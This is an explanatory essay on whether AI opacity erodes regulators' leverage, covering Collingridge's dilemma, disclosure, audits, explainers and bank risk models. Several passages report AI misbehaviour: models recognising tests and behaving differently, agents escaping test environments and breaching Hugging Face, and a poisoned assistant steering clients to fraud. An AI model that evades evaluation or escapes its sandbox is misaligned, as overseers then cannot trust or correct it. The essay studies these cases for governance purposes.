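# Does Regulation Get Harder or Easier as AI Systems Become More Opaque?

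## What makes an AI system opaque, and what does a regulator need to see?

Banks use AI to approve credit, and hospitals use it to decide which patients to see first. An AI system is opaque when an overseer cannot tell how or why it behaves as it does, whatever the cause. It is legible when the overseer can see the facts needed to judge and correct it.

Opacity matters to governments partly because it affects when they should regulate. If AI systems become harder to understand as they become more capable, and regulators have to understand a system to control it, then a government loses some of its power to intervene with every year of delay and should write rules early, even crude ones. But a government may also be able to make systems legible later with a legibility-forcing rule, which requires firms to provide evidence, records, explanations or access that they otherwise would not. In that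 case, it can wait until it knows what the harms are.

In the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (May 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala took the pessimistic view that nobody can translate the reasoning inside these systems into human terms, so a person whose loan application is rejected for reasons no one can explain has no real way to appeal. People who trust in later rules tend to cite medicines, which a company may sell only after showing a regulator evidence that they meet a standard (pre-market approval). With less confidence, they cite over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts agreed privately between two parties instead of on an exchange, with a value that depends on another asset or event.

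Both camps are arguing about governance leverage, a regulator's ability to detect a problem and get it corrected at acceptable cost. Opacity makes problems harder to detect. Entrenchment makes them harder to correct, because so much depends on the technology that changing it has become expensive or politically impossible. These are separate problems, though people often conflate them. A regulator can understand a system perfectly and be unable to change it, or not understand a system and still be able to switch it off quickly. A rule that forces systems to be more legible helps with opacity but does very little about entrenchment.

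### Why the weights do not explain the behaviour

In ordinary software, a programmer writes each rule. If a bank's program turns down every applicant under 21, some line of code does that, and anyone who can read the programming language can find it.

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, has no such line. It turns the input into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. The numbers the network multiplies by are called its weights, and they are set by training rather than chosen by a person. Training starts with random weights, runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions the network does its job well, but no document records how it does it. Dario Amodei, who runs the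 AI developer Anthropic, wrote in an April 2025 essay that ordinary software does a thing because a person programmed it in, whereas generative AI systems are, in his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase, "grown more than" built.

Someone who has all the weights can rerun the calculation and check every multiplication, but still have no useful explanation of why a particular applicant was refused. Each weight contributes to a huge number of different outputs, and what the network has learned about income, for example, is usually spread across many weights. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats this opacity as a lasting property of such systems, which even full access to the weights may not overcome.

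The opacity of a model's weights may not be enduring. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes giving OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 raw weights of a small network and asking which computer game the network had learned to play. Without running any code, Astra correctly answered Breakout, with 99% confidence. In a harder exercise, it found a fault in a language model with about 0.8 billion weights, edited 0.016% of them, and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026), the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that the game network's inputs carried labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that three lines of code turn its first layer into a picture from which a person could guess most of the games. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can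 interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports that a much smaller model than Astra could also read the game weights. Some information can therefore be read directly from weights, but the language model in the harder exercise has some 46,000 times as many weights as the game network, and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are far larger again. It is also easier to identify what a network is for than to explain why it produced a particular output.

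Interpretability research tries to answer such questions by examining a model's internal computations. Nanda (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it can measure progress. The chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer or act, is easier to read than those computations because it is in plain language, but it is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is the broader term for how well an observer can identify properties of a model's behaviour, such as misconduct, from its reasoning, actions or internals.

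### Which kinds of opacity disclosure can cure

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity. A company or a state may keep the system secret, the person examining it may lack the training to understand it, or the algorithm may work at a scale too large for people to reason through.

Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to fix. Some American courts use a program named COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its method is a trade secret, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not check it. The court instead required written warnings and barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. A disclosure order would therefore restore oversight.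 *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this kind of opacity "shallow", meaning that somebody in power could justify the output but has chosen not to.

Firms usually defend that choice by saying that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help applicants game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that both dangers can be real, but add that they also give a firm a convenient reason to hide its errors. They would not leave the decision about disclosure to the firm.

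A regulator gains little from a technical file it lacks the expertise to understand, though hiring and funding help. A large volume of submissions causes a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices containing AI by early 2025. Its reviewers can assess most of them individually, but the agency has lost about 15% of its staff while submissions are rising. It can triage, but Rost points out that this still leaves some submissions unreviewed.

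The scale of the computation is the hardest of Burrell's sources of opacity to remedy, because handing over the weights gives a regulator only billions of numbers. Cofone and Strandburg think people overstate even this difficulty. A firm can disclose what data it trained on, its main design choices, and how often the system errs and for whom, even if no one can follow the arithmetic. That seems right for a regulator who wants to know whether a system works badly. But such disclosures will not meet the standard in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which holds that people cannot recognise a power as rightful without access to its reasons or to some credible substitute, however accurate the system is.

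Rost, who works at the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Oregon, keeps Burrell's principle that the remedy should fit the cause and adds to her list of causes. Some of his additions are institutional. For instance, European law leaves technical standards bodies to turn words like "fairness" into specifications, and meaning can get lost in the process. Opening up the drafting helps in part. Another addition is the lack of a way to measure capabilities, which disclosure does not provide. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but nobody can count an AI system's capabilities. A test can show that a model is able to do something but cannot prove that it is unable.

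Rost calls opacity adversarial when the system reacts to the inspection. Some frontier models can recognise when they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and then behave differently, so the results no longer show how they behave in ordinary use. Anthropic has revised Petri, its automated auditing tool, to make the scenarios more realistic for this reason. According to Rost, disclosure fails here because an evaluator with the weights and the training logs may still be unable to predict what the model will do after the test.

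Rost uses his last category, self-referential opacity, for cases where an AI company writes the safety standard, runs the evaluation and interprets the result. Publishing more does not help much while the same company controls both the disclosure and its interpretation. An outside overseer would help, and a legislature can create one, so this opacity seems to come more from a gap in the law than from a limit on what anyone could see.

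### How far the comparison behind this scheme can carry it

Rost drew his kinds of opacity from a comparison of six governance arrangements: sentencing software in US states, the FDA's regime for AI devices, the EU's AI Act, international nuclear safeguards (proposed as a model for AI), the UK's AI Security Institute, and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. He graded each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six questions: whether it justifies its decisions publicly, whether it can hold someone to account, whether an outsider can correct or halt the system, whether affected people can contest decisions, whether authority sits at a workable level, and whether the arrangement would survive a shock. Rost assigned all 36 grades himself.

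Rost claims that opacity changes in kind, and oversight comes under more strain, as AI systems become more capable than their overseers. With the nuclear analogy left out and the cases ordered from the least capable systems to the most capable, the numbers of strained or failing grades are 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6. The trend is weak, and dropping the voluntary commitments, which account for the 6, leaves only 3, 1, 3 and 4. A worse problem, which Rost admits, is that in his sample the weakest institutions also oversee the most capable systems. The FDA dates from 1906 and can order recalls, while the voluntary commitments date from 2023 and are not binding. Ordering the cases by the maturity of the institution would fit the grades about as well.

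Ordinary secrecy also persists among frontier AI companies. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. Their seven questions were agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). A disclosure law could change all of these terms.

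The grades for correcting or halting a system are more instructive than the overall trend. The FDA's grade is strong. The UK institute's staff examine frontier models directly, but it gets a failing grade because it had no legal power to demand access, require changes or block a release. Rost observes that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system.

### Four tasks and one refused loan

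A regulator with leverage can detect a harm, trace it to a cause, compel a change, and verify that the change worked. For example, a bank's neural network might refuse a woman a loan, and a regulator might suspect that the network refuses women too often.

Detecting the pattern requires little more than the system's outputs. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers that treated two groups more or less unequally, and then trained a second network, a probe, to estimate the size of each gap from 4 to 100 queries. Except with the smallest probes, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Internal access adds little because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs. Cofone and Strandburg would let a strong disparity of this sort trigger a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which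 the bank would have to rebut. The regulator could therefore demand disclosure before anyone knew what caused the disparity.

Tracing the cause is harder. The gap might come from past lending decisions in the training data, an input that stands in for sex, or an update by the bank's software supplier last month. A regulator can check some of this without inspecting the model's internals. Under Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, authorities may examine the datasets behind a high-risk system and, in limited circumstances, its source code. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) notes that they normally don't get the full model and can't run new cases through it. It proposes an explainer (a tool that gives a simplified description of what a complex model does) that needs only the datasets.

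How much that restriction matters depends on the cause. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an invented case in which an AI assistant steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer, who has the model's weights and training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, which has its logs, reaches medium confidence. The outside regulator sees only outputs and cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the input it was given. Explaining why the network refused this one woman can also require access to its internals, and Marwala's complaint is strongest there. But a regulator with the right to resubmit her application with one entry changed could learn a good deal from the answers.

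A regulator needs legal authority to compel a change, but it doesn't need to understand the network. It can order the bank to stop using the model and send applications to loan officers. If every bank in the country rents the same model and has let its loan officers go, that order would stop lending, so the regulator probably won't give it. This kind of entrenchment would constrain the regulator just as much if the model were perfectly legible.

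If everyone could trust the bank, verification would just repeat detection. Goyal and colleagues tested what happens without that trust, using 1,500 classifiers whose developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. They scored the probe on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With access only to yes-or-no decisions, it stayed at about 0.5, however many queries or however much computing power it had. Adding the raw score behind each decision raised the result by 0.08 on average, the last internal layer by another 0.06, and the first layer by a further 0.05. The regulator may also be testing the wrong model, since a supplier may have replaced the original after the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, time-stamped record that links each observed behaviour to a model version and its settings, which a regulator could use without understanding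 the model's weights.

Unlike a loan model, which has one kind of output and a harm that an auditor can count, a frontier model writes free text on any subject, and the harm may be a lie. Goyal and colleagues found that access to a model's internals helps a lot in detecting lies. Across four language models, a probe with one internal layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. This is some evidence against Rost's unqualified claim that disclosure cannot help with a system that deceives its examiners, but it is weak so far because the probes did much worse on unfamiliar types of lie. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on the type they had trained on and 0.67 on other types.

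## Why might governments lose leverage as AI grows more complex?

### Collingridge's dilemma

Debates about when to regulate a technology still start from *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the British scholar David Collingridge. To avoid a technology's harms, he wrote, a society must know about them and must be able to change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

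Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time Collingridge wrote, anyone could see these effects, but the car was entrenched, because so many other technologies had grown up around it that changing it meant changing them too. Engineers in 1908 knew how a car worked but not what millions of cars would do, so their ignorance did not come from opacity.

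Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation invoke it far more than they engage with the rest of his argument. He gave up on better forecasting and advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo at little expense. In practice that meant keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. He distrusted projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Frontier AI also needs heavy capital and specialised infrastructure, although a bank can replace one model with another much faster than a country can replace its power stations.

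Collingridge's advice to keep technology easy to correct requires some of the foresight that he had ruled out. Correctability costs developers money, and Croy (1996) objects in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of air pollution or of monitoring it. Croy proposes more modestly that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct. Even then, as Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* points out, a reversible decision is of little use if the harm is done before anyone reverses it.

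### What opacity adds to the dilemma

In Collingridge's account, a government that waits to regulate a technology loses control over it but learns more about it. The strongest form of the decay claim is that with AI, the government may lose control without learning much. On this view, people come to depend on AI as they did on the car, which makes it hard to change. Regulators still learn little from experience, because the systems become more opaque and developers replace them before anyone has understood them.

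The computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Robert West came close to this position in an editorial in *Science* in June 2026. They argued that the time in which people can still make sense of AI is shrinking, because the systems are developing faster than human understanding of them. They warned that if researchers do not keep working to make AI intelligible, society could end up relying on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) takes this line as its starting point. Horvitz and West also worried that AI systems may learn what people want, and the fears and needs behind it, while people understand less and less about the systems. A system trained to win approval may also weaken the scepticism people would need to object to it.

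Horvitz and West warn about what could happen if researchers neglect the problem, but they do not treat the loss of leverage as inevitable. Their sentence also does not separate opacity from entrenchment. Which of the two matters more depends on how the government loses its leverage.

### How leverage could drain away

Checking an AI system can take more work as the system improves. Wang (2026) proved this in *The Verification Tax* for calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated medical model gives a diagnosis with 99% confidence, it should be wrong about once in a hundred times. To check this, an auditor needs to find cases where the model was wrong, and a better model makes fewer errors. Suppose a model makes errors at a rate ε and the auditor wants to detect a calibration gap of about the same size. If the auditor takes test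 cases as they come, the audit needs on the order of 1/ε² cases with known answers, so cutting the error rate from one in ten to one in a hundred multiplies the work by a hundred. If the auditor can choose which cases to test, the requirement falls to about 1/ε, and the same improvement multiplies the work by only ten.

An audit can require more labelled data than exists. In Wang's illustration of an audit under the EU's AI Act, the auditor has to check calibration to within two percentage points for ten groups of patients, the smallest making up 5% of the total. That takes 1.25 million labelled cases, but only about 700,000 suitable medical-imaging labels are available. Using a second AI model to grade the first does not solve the problem, because a grader without the right answers cannot rule out a large calibration error.

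Opacity only partly explains why rare errors in AI systems are hard to count, since they are hard to count in any system. Wang finds that access to a model's weights helps only if it narrows down the forms the errors could take, which an overseer who understood the model could do. Some of AI's most impressive work is also easy to check. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* notes that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science with proofs that anyone can verify by machine in minutes. Engineering, biotechnology and defence have no comparable way to check results.

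Secrecy also makes AI harder to oversee. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion into its own systems five days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's testing, but it needed OpenAI to explain the cause. Holz therefore slightly overstates the problem when he says that nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified what had happened.

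Regulators also lose leverage when the people who understand AI go to work for the companies that build it. Just Security reports that about 20% of new AI PhDs went into industry two decades ago and about 70% do now. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. These figures are several years old, but the shift toward industry contributes to one of Burrell's sources of opacity, the examiner's lack of expertise.

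The experts a government hires also need to be independent. Collingridge worried about fields dominated by a few specialists. Genus and Stirling recall his example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

Governments can also lose leverage by depending on an AI system, as the US Defense Department found when it tried to stop using Anthropic's model Claude. The department had asked Anthropic to lift some of its limits on military use. Anthropic refused, citing the risk of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. It planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August but missed the target because so many of its systems used Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report that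 draws on the BBC. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) puts the delay at more than a month, even though officials had fast-tracked the move of classified work (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, so the law did not ultimately block it (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

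Opacity had no visible part in that delay. The department knew what it wanted to remove, but entrenchment slowed it down. It still completed the removal in about eight months, which counts against the more fatalistic versions of the decay claim. It did so by switching to OpenAI, Google and xAI, so we can learn a good deal from the episode about dependence on one company, but very little about dependence on AI. A regulator that wanted a whole country to use less AI could not do so by switching suppliers.

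Companies that many people depend on also gain political influence. Just Security observes that most governments already worry more about regulating AI too much than too little, because they fear that the industry will move elsewhere. Shen's *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* adds that rival states use AI rules against each other, which makes it harder for them to learn from one another. A government can still act if it accepts the economic losses. Between 2020 and 2023, China broke up some of its technology companies, including Alibaba, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value.

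Governments might lose leverage mainly through entrenchment, but opacity gives AI companies an extra argument. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson describes a similar pattern in fisheries. When nobody knows how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure pushes officials towards optimistic estimates, and people overfish despite laws against it. An AI developer has the same advantage when a regulator cannot show that a model is dangerous.

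Finally, copies of a model can spread beyond anyone's control. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, an order to the developer can't remove those copies. A perfectly legible model would be just as hard to recall, so the problem doesn't depend on opacity. It also differs from entrenchment, because the copies would be beyond control even if nobody depended on them, but both problems leave a regulator able to see a problem and unable to correct it.

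### Barnett's fifteen pathways

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how governments could lose control. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. He asks whether major governments could still impose such a halt if they came to believe further development posed unacceptable risks.

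Barnett's plan for a halt relies on controlling computing power. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. They would also inspect one another. Barnett then lists fifteen developments that could make the plan fail and gives his judgement of how reversible each is.

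| Barnett's rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse (five) | Training methods keep getting more efficient; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer, undercut limits on training; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases such a model; someone releases a model that can operate without people |
| Difficult to reverse (six) | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chip production; developers learn to train large models across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI and support its development; geopolitical changes make agreement harder |
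| Reversible (four) | Someone finds a way to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain influence; states refuse international inspection; states lack the means or will to deter violations |

More efficient training could make the plan fail even if everyone follows the rules. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years, and at the fastest it would take about three in two years. A government could lower its limit to keep up, but it would soon be trying to monitor clusters small enough to hide in an office, and it could not remove researchers' knowledge of the more efficient methods.

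A dangerous model that never leaves its developer's servers is also a lasting problem. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Even if a government had every copy deleted, it could not prove this to a rival. Monitoring would then have to detect anyone running the model, which takes far fewer chips than training it.

Barnett rates social dependence as difficult to reverse and company influence as reversible. These are the mechanisms closest to entrenchment, but neither is on his list of nearly irreversible changes. The changes he thinks most permanent involve knowledge and files, which people can copy at almost no cost.

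He later presents inscrutability as a reason governments may miss the moment to act, not as one of the fifteen pathways. Before a developer trains a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. Nor does anyone know how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous further development on its own. In his account, opacity doesn't take away governments' power to stop AI, but it keeps them from knowing how long they will have it, so they may pass a point of no return without noticing.

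Barnett's aim is also much more demanding than ordinary regulation, because to enforce a halt, governments must prevent even one dangerous model from appearing anywhere in the world. A financial regulator that wants banks to stop discriminating can tolerate some violations and correct them later, and it can still inspect a bank even if training gets cheaper. Barnett accepts that much of his monitoring would matter less to a government content with legal liability or company reports. But he argues that a government would need largely the same tools to slow or steer development as to stop it, so his list is relevant to some less drastic policies too.

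### Does opacity cancel what experience teaches?

The claim that governments' leverage decays depends on both growing entrenchment, which was already part of Collingridge's argument, and opacity that keeps regulators from learning about harms as AI is used. Regulators can still learn about many harms despite the opacity. Understanding the car engine did not show people what its exhaust would do to Los Angeles. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced the city's smog to exhaust only in the 1950s, more than forty years after Collingridge's starting point of 1908. Similarly, a regulator can count the people a neural network refuses for loans without understanding the network. Such harms are frequent and visible in the outputs, so the regulator learns more the longer banks use the network.

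Opacity takes away more of what regulators gain from experience when harms are rare or when a model behaves differently under test. Regulators then have few cases to learn from, or misleading ones, and without understanding how the model works they have little else to go on.

How quickly developers replace AI systems may matter as much as how opaque the systems are. Parson points out that operators of complex systems such as nuclear plants and aircraft learn about their risks mainly by running stable designs for a long time, and lose some of that knowledge after a major innovation. AI developers rarely keep a design stable for long. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that a language model's average training error falls predictably as developers scale it up, but its particular abilities appear unpredictably. Each new model therefore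 brings back some of the ignorance of the early stage. Audits also go out of date. In Wang's examples, drift in a system or its surroundings makes a calibration check obsolete within months in medicine and within hours in financial trading.

Regulators are never completely ignorant of a new technology's likely effects, however. Croy observes that someone assessing the electric car in 1990 could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the petrol car in 1908. Likewise, regulators of the next language model will know how people used and misused the last one.

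Nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of his dilemma, also suggests that a technology can be well controlled even when its risks are poorly understood. Nobody could calculate the risks of a reactor accurately, but Parson counts only one large failure at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with no projected deaths from the radiation. He credits layered safeguards, a small number of competently run sites, and the absence of serious political opposition to strict control. He also concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters, and he counts Chernobyl as a real catastrophe. The training of frontier models is also concentrated at a small number of sites, since most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but the use of those models is not.

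### What can go wrong with early rules

People who think governments lose leverage as AI grows more complex usually conclude that governments should act early. Kolt and colleagues compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone has full information and may achieve little once the disease has spread. But the comparison holds only if the early measure addresses the right threat, and a government acting on poor information may misjudge the threat.

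Lawmakers who regulate a technology early have trouble defining what the law should cover. Parson recalls clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, which scientists evaded through small advances that fell outside the wording. He considers AI similarly ill-defined, with a single name covering activities that carry very different risks. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) finds that some early attempts to regulate cyber activities reached too far. Rules can also change behaviour without reducing harm. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that regulation often moves a harm somewhere else and that compliance can become mere show. Kehoe's lead limit shows that a mistaken standard can look authoritative because the leading expert supports it.

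Parson proposes writing early rules that regulators can later tighten, loosen or redirect, which applies Collingridge's remedy to the law itself. The EU tried to do some of this in its AI Act, which is hard to amend as a whole but lets officials update certain key provisions. Kolt and colleagues find it unclear, however, what evidence would lead officials to add a system to the high-risk list or remove one. Flexibility has a drawback here too, since a rule that is easy to correct may also be easy to abolish. The American executive order on AI of October 2023 left agencies plenty of discretion, and a new president revoked it in January 2025.

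Rules that mainly gather information are safer to adopt early, because a government can write them without knowing in advance which harm to prevent. Barnett recommends that governments start tracking AI chips now and require developers to report their models' capabilities and any incidents. If the danger turned out to be small, the government would have wasted some money and paperwork. The government would learn of a large danger sooner, but it could not use the reports to take back a model that someone had already released.

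## Does a regulator have to understand how a model works?

Reports from developers help a regulator only if it can act on them, but it can act without understanding how a model works. The claim that governments lose leverage over opaque systems assumes otherwise. A regulator can allow only models that are simple enough to read in full. It can allow complex models as long as a simplified description of each one meets its conditions. Or it can ignore how a model works and judge the results, as in a clinical trial of a drug.

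### A lender, a regulator and a partial view

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses the choice between simple models and partial explanations as a game between a regulator and a firm, such as a lender. The lender builds a function that predicts an applicant's chance of repayment from their credit file, and wants the predictions to be as accurate as possible. The regulator values accuracy too, but it also wants something the lender does not care about, such as a smaller gap between minority applicants' scores and everyone else's. The two sides therefore have different ideal functions.

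The lender's function has too many parameters to communicate, so the regulator sees it only through an explainer. In this game, the explainer is a linear regression of the lender's scores on a few variables. It shows only how much the scores rise or fall, on average, with each variable.

The regulator first picks the variables and sets the weight each must have in the explanation. The lender can then use any function, however complex, whose explanation shows those weights. Its best reply is to comply on the variables the regulator can see and keep its preferred function for the rest. Suppose the score depends on past defaults and on whether the applicant has a home-equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against their house. In good times such a credit line is a sign that someone will repay, but in a recession it is a sign that they won't. If the regulator worries about recessions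 but its explainer covers only past defaults, it will control the weight on past defaults while the lender keeps counting the credit line in the applicant's favour.

If the regulator allows only simple models, it can control the whole function because it can read it, but it loses the parts of its ideal function that even the best simple one can't capture. If it allows complex models with an explainer, it loses the parts of its disagreement with the lender that the explainer doesn't capture. Simple models are therefore better for the regulator only when its ideal function is easier to describe simply than the disagreement is.

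An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose the best simple model has a squared error of 40 relative to the regulator's ideal. On the same scale, the regulator's total disagreement with the lender is 20, and the explainer catches 15 of it. Requiring a simple model then leaves an error of 40, while using the explainer leaves 5. Even if the explainer caught nothing, the error would be only 20, so the regulator would do better to leave the lender alone than to ban complex models. If the disagreement grew to 100 and the explainer still caught only 15, the remaining error would be 85, and the ban would be the better choice.

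The same reasoning applies to choosing the explainer's variables. Blattner and colleagues prove that the best explainer uses the variables that best predict the disagreement between the lender and the regulator. For a regulator worried about a gap between two groups, those are the variables that best predict which group an applicant belongs to. Many existing explainers instead summarise a model's average behaviour, so they pick the variables that account for most of the variation in its scores. These can include past defaults even when the lender and the regulator agree about them, in which case there is no point in including them.

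Using a simple model can even create a conflict between the company that builds it and the hospital that uses it. Suppose the company trains a diagnostic model on one population of patients, the hospital uses it on another, and they agree on what each symptom means. A flexible model can be right for both populations, but a simple one has to trade accuracy on some patients for accuracy on others, and the company and the hospital would want different trade-offs.

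### What happened with real credit files

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained the lender's model on 80% of the files, using 518 variables and boosted trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The explainers and the simple models each used five variables. The lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

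| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (points) | Variation in repayment explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 28% |
| Complex, general explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 21% |
| Complex, explainer targeted at the group gap | about 0 | 4.0 | 21% |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 15% |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 12% |

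The complex model with a targeted explainer had a smaller approval gap and predicted repayment better than either simple model. According to the paper's introduction, a very simple model reduces the gap by only 1.0 point, but in the results 1.0 point is the gap that remains under the regulator's preferred simple model. Simple models therefore reduced the gap more than the introduction indicates, and their main weakness was that they predicted repayment poorly.

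The general explainer selected variables that record trouble with debt, such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted one included more variables that reflect access to credit, such as a person's average card limit. Its near-zero approval gap depends partly on the 85% cut-off, since average scores still differed by 4.0 points, slightly more than under the regulator's simple model. Oversight also reduced the predictive power of the lender's model by about a quarter.

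The simple models in this test were also a weak comparison because they used only five variables. An ordinary linear regression on all 518 variables explained 26% of the variation, nearly as much as the boosted trees, so most of the lost accuracy came from dropping variables and little from giving up a complex method. Nobody could keep 518 weights in mind, but a regulator could look up any one of them, so a rule that allowed linear models with many variables might have done much better than the test suggests.

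In another test, the regulator cared about losses in a recession. Blattner and colleagues took 50,000 people whom card companies had recently turned down and assumed that all of them would default in a recession and none would otherwise. Both explainers cut the model's error in the recession by about 12%. They performed about equally well because the variables that predicted default in a recession were similar to those that predicted default in general.

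### When results are enough

A regulator may not need an explainer to limit the group gap. Blattner and colleagues note that their penalty on the gap is equivalent to a cap on it. A regulator who knew which applicants belonged to which group could measure the gap in the lender's scores and impose the cap directly. The lender would then have an incentive to find the most accurate function that complied.

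The recession is different, because the regulator has to act before it happens. Penalties for bad results come late, and even in ordinary times the credit files took up to two years to show whether someone had defaulted. When many borrowers do default, the regulator can't easily tell a reckless lender from an unlucky one. A lender that expects fines for bad luck may refuse people who would have repaid. Blattner and colleagues therefore favour using both explanations before a model goes into use and penalties afterwards.

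### German banks and their own risk models

The lender in the game wants accurate predictions, so it has no reason to distort the part of its function that the regulator cannot see. It fills in that part exactly as it would without a regulator. A bank, however, has an incentive to distort that part if a more pessimistic prediction costs it money.

Germany created that incentive in 2007, when it adopted the international banking rules known as Basel II. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or capital, so that they can absorb losses. The older method set a flat requirement for most corporate loans. Basel II let a bank use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve every model, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally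 for at least three years. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 1,603 German banks. Only 45 of them, mostly large ones, chose the new method.

These 45 banks moved their loans to the new method one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models, and they also reported default estimates for portfolios that were still waiting. A company could therefore have loans from two banks in the same year, both of which estimated its chance of default but only one of which used the estimate to set the capital requirement. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 22 to 29% lower where they determined the capital requirement.

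The low estimates were also wrong. In every year from 2008 to 2012, more borrowers defaulted in the portfolios under the new method than the banks had predicted. In the portfolios that had not yet switched, the predictions were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards, so the financial crisis does not explain the difference. Yet the banks charged more interest on the loans they had reported as safer, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, which suggests they knew about the risk.

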